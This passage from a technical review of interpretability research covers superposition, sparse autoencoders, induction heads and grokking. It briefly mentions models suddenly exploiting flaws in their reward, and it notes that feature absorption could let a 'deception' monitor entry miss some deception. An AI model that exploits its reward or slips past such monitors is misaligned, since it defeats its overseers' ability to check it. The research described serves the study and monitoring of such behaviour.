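The replicators trained their networks four times as long as in the original paper. They also used random starting points and repeated attempts for each attack, which the paper described but the released code left out. Their numbers differ from the paper's but show the same trend.

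The account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. If the feature directions of two networks differ only by a rotation, the networks have the same overlaps and the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds and tried each network's attacks on the others. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5% of the attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a way that pushed every network towards the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The replication found the same trend, again with different magnitudes.

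### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer just before the output. For classes other than the source and target, they measured the correlation between an attack's effect on each class and the overlap of that class's direction with w_t − w_s. With ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The narrowest layer is artificial and cut accuracy on clean images from 89% to 59%. They also saw the effect without a narrow layer, when strong weight decay confined the activations to a few dimensions.

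These correlations show that interference shapes an attack, but not that the network would resist attacks without it. Shi and colleagues note that, in the same experiments, adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. So reducing the overlap between classes at the output was not enough to protect the network. Interference in earlier layers might still matter, but the experiment did not measure it.

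Gorton and Lewis studied earlier layers in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and argued that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. At the last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 to 351. Both measurements are indirect. For example, adversarial training could make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason.

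*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against the simple version of the claim. It also uses sparse autoencoders, but estimates the effective number of features as exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is dictionary entry i's share of the total activation. Four equally active entries give a count of 4, while one dominant entry gives a count near 1. If robustness required less superposition, adversarial training should always lower this number.

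Whether adversarial training raised or lowered the number of effective features depended on the task and the size of the network. With two classes, it as much as doubled the number. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60% in some layers, though wide enough networks still gained features. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, early layers lost up to half their effective features while deep layers gained up to four times as many.

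The count depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparisons rather than as a literal number of features. The count also does not measure how harmful the overlaps are. A robust network could represent more features but arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the interference. Gorton and Lewis found something like this in their toy networks, which after adversarial training were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

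The toy experiments and their replication show that interference can cause adversarial vulnerability, but the evidence that it is the main cause in ordinary image classifiers is weak and partly contradictory.

### Memorization and double descent

Superposition may also help explain memorization. A network could memorize a passage of text by giving it its own feature, and such features would interfere little because only one passage appears at a time. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues tested this idea by training the toy model on limited datasets with 10,000 sparse features. In the main experiment, the model had two dimensions.

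On small datasets, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activation vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon. The network represented each example as a feature. On large datasets, it represented five of the real features as a pentagon and largely left out the others. Between these extremes, test loss rose and then fell as the dataset grew. This is an instance of double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the model or dataset grows.

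Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern. In Adam Jermyn's replication, the networks switched to real features at about 20,000 examples rather than 5,000, and neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He also found that networks trained on features of different sparsity all switched once each feature had appeared about ten times, though this was less clear in wider networks. Henighan and colleagues called their work very preliminary, and their experiments do not show that language models memorize in this way.

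## Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

To test for superposition in a language model, researchers first have to estimate its features from the activations. For this they need a set of more directions than the layer has dimensions, called a dictionary. Principal component analysis cannot produce one because it returns at most one direction per dimension.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to avoid polysemantic neurons by training a network without superposition, but gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four equally likely contexts are each followed by a different token, and the network has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires in one context, the network has to guess among three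 tokens the rest of the time, and the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69.

The team turned instead to sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues point out that these build on decades of research in sparse coding and dictionary learning, which safety researchers were now applying to the internal activations of neural networks.

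### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x with m entries and computes n numbers from it, where n is usually much larger than m. It then tries to rebuild x from those numbers:

- f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Column i of W_dec, written d_i, is the direction of dictionary entry i, and f_i is how active that entry is. Training minimizes the average of

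|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i |d_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the f_i to zero. The factor |d_i| prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty simply by shrinking f_i and lengthening d_i.

As an example, suppose a layer has four dimensions and its activation at the second "John" in "When John and Mary went to the store, John" is (3.1, 5.2, 2.0, 0.8). The decoder's bias is zero, and three dictionary entries are active:

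| Entry | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 5 | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Shopping | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2 | (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0) |
| Repeated word | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The contributions add up to (3, 5.2, 2.2, 0.8), so the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 and the penalty is 8λ. Without the third entry, "repeated word", the error would be 0.81 and the penalty 7λ. Dropping that entry therefore gives a lower total when λ is above 0.76. A higher λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

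More powerful search methods could find sparser combinations of features. Bricken and colleagues avoided these methods partly because they might recover features that the network itself cannot use. An encoder with one linear step and a ReLU is about as powerful as the network's own feedforward layers.

### The one-layer result

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 entries in detail. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also in response to polysemantic neurons.

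One of Bricken's co-authors rated a mixture of entries and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at the strongest examples. A score above 8 meant that an explanation fitted quite well. The median score was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.

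One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. Removing its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic script. No single neuron matched the entry, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random seed, had a matching entry whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first.

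The team also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and a version with the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. As a control, they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. They could interpret only its entries for single tokens, so the interpretable entries in the original dictionary depended on what the transformer had learned.

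### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is of little use for AI safety, and many people doubted that the method would work on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token.

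Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about 1,000 activating examples for each selected entry matched the entry's label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations almost always matched. An entry for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to the bridge in other languages and in images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. It was harder to measure whether an entry fires every time its concept is present.

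They then fixed entries at artificial values while the model ran:

- With the Golden Gate Bridge entry at 10 times its maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.
- With an entry for errors in code at 3 times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. At −5 times, it predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault were absent.
- With an entry for addition at 5 times its maximum, the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and gave the answer 3.

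These results are good evidence that the entries affect behaviour, because the team labelled the entries using texts where they were active and intervened in texts where they were inactive. However, Shi and colleagues note that the team tuned the intervention strengths by hand and reported selected successes. Templeton and colleagues also found entries related to deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, but warned that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

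### Splitting and absorption

An entry for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet dictionary became two entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had seen it too, and thought it reflected real structure, with larger dictionaries showing the same features in finer detail. That may be right for San Francisco, but the loss can also reward splitting when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with data from only two clusters, in which a dictionary of 1,000 random entries had a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary.

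Absorption is a worse problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes entries that appear to track a word's first letter but fail to fire on some words that start with that letter. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length one. A dictionary with a separate entry for each direction activates both entries on "short", at a penalty of 2λ. If the entry for "short" instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can rebuild the same activation alone, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The entry for S then does not fire on "short", although it still fires on other words that start with S.

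This happened in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Removing the contribution of the entry for "short" reduced the correct first letter's lead by more than 6 logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities), while removing that of any other entry changed the lead by less than 0.5. In the same way, an entry labelled "deception" could miss a kind of deception that has its own entry.

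Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from later entries. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues review, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. However, the method imposes a hierarchy that the model may not use. Shi and colleagues point out that absorption occurs even when the feature directions do not overlap, so it is a flaw in the autoencoder rather than evidence against superposition.

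### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If autoencoders found the model's own features, two training runs on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and found that only 30% of the entries were shared across seeds. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. Agreement depends on the set-up. In a much smaller dictionary for GPT-2, 94% of the entries had a close match in a second run.

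*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence of these dictionaries. The entries that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable entries have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Together, though, they span subspaces that do reappear, even though the individual directions within them change. This supports the information in the dictionary more than the labels on its entries, because a description of an unstable entry may not apply to anything in the next run.

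### What the dictionary leaves out

The Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. They also missed some rare concepts. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. The team estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working entries. Making a dictionary larger is not enough to provide these, because about 65% of the largest dictionary's entries never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

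Larger dictionaries may not remove the error completely. For a layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote a fitted curve for the unexplained share of variance with n entries:

0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317

This gives about 0.22 at a million entries and never falls below 0.186. That limit is an extrapolation, so a different method might get below it. The reconstruction error is not just noise, though. When researchers built an interpretable account of a behaviour in a small model and then removed the error from the residual stream, the model broke down.

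Templeton and colleagues argue that a concept without its own dictionary entry can still be represented in the reconstruction. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. A direction's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. One autoencoder used 593 entries for a high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the model's output, while another, trained to preserve the model's behaviour as well as later activations, used two.

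### Dictionaries that barely moved

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether good scores show that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four leading kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

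For real activations, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, nobody knows the true directions. The team instead handicapped the autoencoders by freezing the encoder or decoder at its random starting values. In the mildest version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8, or about 37 degrees, of its random start. In the headline comparisons, the handicapped dictionaries nearly matched the fully trained ones:

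| Evaluation | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when an entry fires from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A dictionary for Gemma had 73,728 entries, so some were bound to match any given concept by chance. The shuffled-weights control that Bricken and colleagues used could not have detected this, because they randomized the transformer's weights but still trained the dictionary.

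Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders themselves. The restricted dictionaries could also still learn a lot, including thresholds and whichever matrix was not frozen. With a completely frozen decoder, explained variance fell to 0.58. Several popular scores barely reflect the effect of training, but Shi and colleagues report that a more demanding test does. In that test, researchers try to change GPT-2's answer in sentences like the one about John and Mary by editing only a few entries, and random directions do much worse than trained ones.

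### What the evidence establishes

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The last column applies their scale to sparse autoencoders.

| Level | Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activations contain information about the feature | Good for many named concepts |
| 2 | A given kind of decoder can read its value accurately | Mixed; simple linear probes usually do better |
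| 3 | The method has found the network's own direction for it | Weak outside artificial data |
| 4 | The network behaves the same with the reconstruction in place of the activations | Approximate |
| 5 | Changing the feature changes behaviour as predicted | Good for selected entries |
| 6 | The features explain the computation and predict the results of new interventions | Limited to particular cases |

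Chess gives an unusually clear test of level 2 because the state of the board is known. On a transformer trained on chess moves, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, against 0.98 for linear probes. When the transformer had random weights, dictionaries scored 0.01. This suggests that the dictionaries recover something the model learned but miss part of it. Unlike probes, they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

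For level 6, Anthropic researchers used a related method to trace how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. They found the resulting explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Evidence for one level does not establish the others. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment supports level 5 even if the model has no single direction for the bridge, and it does not show that features outnumber dimensions. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so 34 million entries are not evidence of 34 million features. Sparse autoencoders assume superposition, and their successes show that the assumption is useful for language models but do not test it directly.

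### Taking apart the weights instead

The main alternative, parameter decomposition, divides up the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read one direction and write to one other. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. During training, the method shrinks the pieces estimated to be unimportant by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. It recovered the known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to a language model with 67 million weights. Shi and colleagues report that it used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces regardless of how many were available, which suggests less splitting than in activation dictionaries. However, removing any combination of supposedly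 unimportant pieces should be harmless, and some combinations changed the output substantially. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities moved, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40.2 after 320 steps. The method has also not yet been shown to work on models close to the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

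## Induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers at Anthropic found induction heads by working directly through the weights of transformers with at most two layers and no feedforward parts. Soon afterwards, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might do most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. Part of the motivation was the hope that understanding such mechanisms would help make models safe. In-context learning means that a model uses information in its prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. The account of how induction heads work has held up well, but whether they do most in-context learning depends heavily on how you measure it.

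### The circuit on one short string

Suppose a prompt reads:

> Mary Smith met John. Mary

A model with induction heads will tend to continue with "Smith", even if that name never appeared in its training data. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds what it finds there to the residual stream. If every word and the full stop is one token, the stream then holds this information:

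| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary | nothing useful |
| 2 | Smith | preceded by "Mary" |
| 3 | met | preceded by "Smith" |
| 4 | John | preceded by "met" |
| 5 | . | preceded by "John" |
| 6 | Mary | preceded by "." |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 6, it computes its query from the current token, "Mary". Its keys come from the right-hand column of the table, so only the key at position 2 matches. If the attention score is 6 there and 0 at the other five positions, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 5), or about 0.99. The value at position 2 encodes the token "Smith", and the head's output raises the score of "Smith" as the next token.

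Once "Smith" is in the text, the same steps match position 3, which follows the earlier "Smith", and the head promotes "met". An induction head can repeat a whole passage this way.

The circuit doesn't depend on which words tend to go together, so it also works on nonsense. Olsson and colleagues used this to define induction heads. They showed each model a sequence of random tokens twice and counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raised that token's score (copying). Some models use a different mechanism to get the same result. In GPT-2, the team found evidence that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

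### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the vector at position 2 contains only "Smith" and its position. A head scores position 2 by comparing that vector with the one at position 6. Neither vector contains the fact that "Mary" came just before "Smith", so an earlier head has to add it to the vector at position 2.

A one-layer transformer could still handle short inputs if it were large enough. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved how large it must be, using a puzzle in which Alice has k secret bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice does not know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits.

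They turned this into an induction task. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

The correct continuation is whatever followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her positions and send Bob only the totals, which he combines with his terms to get the answer. For h heads with m numbers each, stored to p bits of precision, her message takes roughly h·m·p bits. If the transformer always solves the task, h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

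A two-layer transformer can implement an induction head with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for heads that match the last k tokens instead of only the last one. These proofs show that a transformer can represent such heads, but not whether training will find them.

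### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They measured in-context learning as the loss at token 50 of a text minus the loss at token 500, so a model that makes good use of the extra 450 tokens gets a high score. The measure is general because it does not require choosing particular tasks, but it does not show what the model has learned from the context.

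In every model with at least two layers, the score rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. It was below 0.15 nats before this window and stayed at about 0.4 afterwards. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

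The models' predictions also changed as you would expect if they had started copying. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Six arguments and their grades

Both changes could have a common cause. For example, models might learn in this window to combine heads from different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. The evidence from the large models is also coarse, since the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

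The second argument therefore comes from an experiment. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position j with the key before it:

k′_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. The key at "Smith" can now contain "Mary" without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump in the score, one-layer models should now show it too, and they did. In two-layer models, the jump came earlier than it had without this change.

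The third argument is the strongest. When the team removed induction heads from small models without feedforward layers, nearly all in-context learning disappeared. In small models with feedforward layers, removing a head also changes what those layers compute from its output, so the result is harder to interpret. The team did not run ablations on the large models.

In these ablations, removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for in-context learning to correct. A model can therefore get a higher score while becoming worse overall.

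The remaining arguments extend the case to large models. In the 13-billion-weight model, some heads that pass the random-token test also perform more abstract tasks. One attends to the corresponding words in a translated sentence. Another handles lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. The fifth argument is that the mechanism could support such behaviour if earlier layers supplied abstract features to match instead of exact tokens. Finally, the measurements look much the same across model sizes, so the mechanism may be the same too.

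Olsson and colleagues graded each argument. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads do most of a model's in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with feedforward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
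| 3. Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| 4. Examples of abstract behaviour | None | None | Plausibility |
| 5. Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| 6. Continuity from small to large | None | None | Analogy |
| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also rates the evidence for the weaker claim that induction heads do some of the in-context learning. It rates that evidence as strong and causal in small models, both attention-only and with MLPs, and as medium in large models.

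### Predicting when the heads form

Later research supports the link between induction heads and sudden improvement on tasks that require copying. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that the loss of transformers trained on a controlled task dropped suddenly as the induction circuit formed. At the end of training, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, although those heads had contributed directly to the output earlier.

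Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out much of the process mathematically. In their task, a transformer receives N pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to produce its label. The transformer has two attention layers, simplified so that their outputs stay separate, and 28D² weights, where D is the length of each item's vector (114,688 weights for D = 64). Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes only 19 independent quantities, whatever the values of D and N.

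The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors together does not change the distribution of the data, so it cannot change the average gradient. The same holds for the labels and the position vectors. Only simple weight matrices are unchanged by every such rotation. Each block must be zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a combination of the identity and one fixed matrix that links the position of an item to that of its label. If the weights start at zero and every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, the weights keep this form throughout training. In an experiment with ordinary training on samples, the final weights had the predicted form.

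Only three of the 19 quantities grew large, and together they make up an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ sends the retrieved label to the output.

When the team held the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly faster.

For this reduced system, Muşat and colleagues proved that γ always emerges first, then β, then α, the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. At the start, the second layer spreads its attention evenly and returns an average of the context, in which the correct label has a share of about 1/N. This gives γ a weak gradient, so it takes time proportional to N to emerge. The gradient for β also depends on the first layer, which spreads its attention evenly too, so it is proportional to 1/N² and β takes time proportional to N². Once β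 and γ are in place, α has a strong gradient and grows quickly, which helps explain why the final improvement looks sudden. The whole process takes time proportional to N², so ten times as many pairs take about a hundred times as long. This second theorem requires further assumptions, including that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other and that the right answer is always in the last pair.

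Language models seem at first to contradict this result. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of sequences in each training update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They found that induction heads start to form after about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

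The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Under the formula, doubling the context size means that induction heads need 30% more tokens to form but 35% fewer updates. A longer context therefore makes them form sooner when measured in updates, whereas in Muşat's task it makes them form later.

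The likely reason is that a longer context has several effects. It makes the right position harder to find. With the scores in the "Mary Smith" example, the matching position gets 99% of the attention among six positions but 29% among a thousand. In ordinary text, however, it also gives each update more tokens to learn from and more repeated pairs of words. Muşat's task has only one prediction per sequence, so extra pairs are mostly a distraction.

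The formula may not apply to every training set-up. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with about a million tokens per update and a context of 8,192 tokens. For those settings, the formula, which estimates when the rise begins and not when it ends, gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the window they reported. Their models spent the first 1.5 billion tokens gradually increasing the learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

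Aoyama and colleagues then studied which data produce induction heads. They varied two properties of artificial text, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that offer a chance to copy, like the second "Mary" in the example, and reliability is how often copying would then give the right answer. Across 60 training runs, a fairly clear boundary separated the data that produced strong induction heads from the data that did not. According to their fitted curve, if 10% of tokens offer a chance to copy, copying has to be right about 37% of the time for strong induction heads to form. If only 1% do, it has to be right about 89% of the time. Repetition alone was not enough. When each token in the underlying process was independent of the one before, no head scored well on prefix matching, even with a frequency and reliability of 90%.

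### Function vectors and few-shot learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Here is one such prompt:

> Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:

The answer, "Cairo", does not appear in the prompt. Literal copying would produce "Athens" or "Beijing", the words that followed the earlier colons.

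The 2022 data already contained a sign that the token-loss score misses this ability. After the abrupt change, a tiny two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model had about the same score. The larger model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens.

Two groups later found another mechanism that might explain few-shot learning. Certain attention heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as "give the capital". Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025).

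To find function-vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced a head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this moved the model towards the right answer. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by this score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score. The two scores were still related, since the top heads of each kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

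This relationship complicates ablation, because removing the strongest induction heads may also remove some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while leaving the top function-vector heads in place, and did the reverse. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

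On the token-loss score, by contrast, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. These results are compatible with Olsson's ablations because the two measure different abilities. Earlier experiments that found induction heads important for few-shot learning had not separated out the heads that do both jobs.

Induction heads could still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggested that induction heads may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. The order of events cannot establish this, so testing it required intervening in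 training.

### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this by excluding from the loss any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If "Mary Smith" appears twice, the second "Smith" does not count, so the model gains nothing by learning to copy it. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. They trained two models with a billion weights, one normally and one with this change, and tested them on 34 few-shot tasks where the model must produce its own answer instead of copying one, like the one about capitals.

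| Measure | Normal training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Mean accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, still scored 93.5% on repetition, so it matters which tokens are ignored, not just how many. The last two rows differ because some tasks have only a few possible answers, and the right one often appears in the examples by chance. The normal model seems to have got part of its accuracy by copying those answers. When the answer could not be copied, the model trained without copying did better. Both models started to acquire the ability at about the same point in training.

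Şahin and colleagues also found that the abrupt rise in the token-loss score appeared in the normal model but not in the one trained without copying. When they measured only tokens that copying could not predict, the rise disappeared from the normal model too. The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues discovered is real, but it mainly reflects the model learning to copy, which helps it predict a large share of ordinary text.

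These results are evidence against the idea that few-shot learning needs the sudden formation of strong induction heads, but they do not rule out a smaller role for such heads, because the method did not remove copying completely. By the end of training, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than in the normal model, and some prefix matching remained. Much of that matching no longer led to copying, since six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the score of the token they attended to. A stricter version, which also ignored near-repetitions, cut repetition accuracy by 89%. When the right answers were kept out of the examples, that model still beat the normal one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they clearly differed. Function-vector heads also developed without strong copying and remained important for the tasks. The tests cover fairly simple tasks and models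 of up to 2.8 billion weights, and accuracy on some tasks, such as translation, was very low under both kinds of training. More complex few-shot learning in larger models could still depend on induction heads.

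## Grokking: how a network learns modular addition

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. It comes with less warning than the formation of induction heads, which coincides with a visible bump in the training loss. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in a study of generalization rather than safety.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" describes small transformers trained to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo a number keeps only the remainder, so 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 12 comes after 11. In the best-known run, the network trained on half the division table and got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved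 until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million to get almost everything right. Networks trained on less data took longer to generalize. On a task about combining permutations, when 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%.

### The algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They were motivated partly by safety, because larger models can suddenly start to exploit flaws in their reward. The team wanted measures that change gradually before that happens.

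The network was a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It read inputs of the form "a b =" and learned to add modulo P = 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay set to 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but it generalized only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

The algorithm puts the numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, and adds their angles. For a whole-number frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/P. The numbers a, b and c then have the angles A = w_k a, B = w_k b and C = w_k c.

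1. The embedding table turns a and b into the sines and cosines of A and B.
2. The attention and feedforward layers combine these using two trigonometric identities:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w_k(a+b−c)), using a third identity, and add up the scores for all the frequencies in use:
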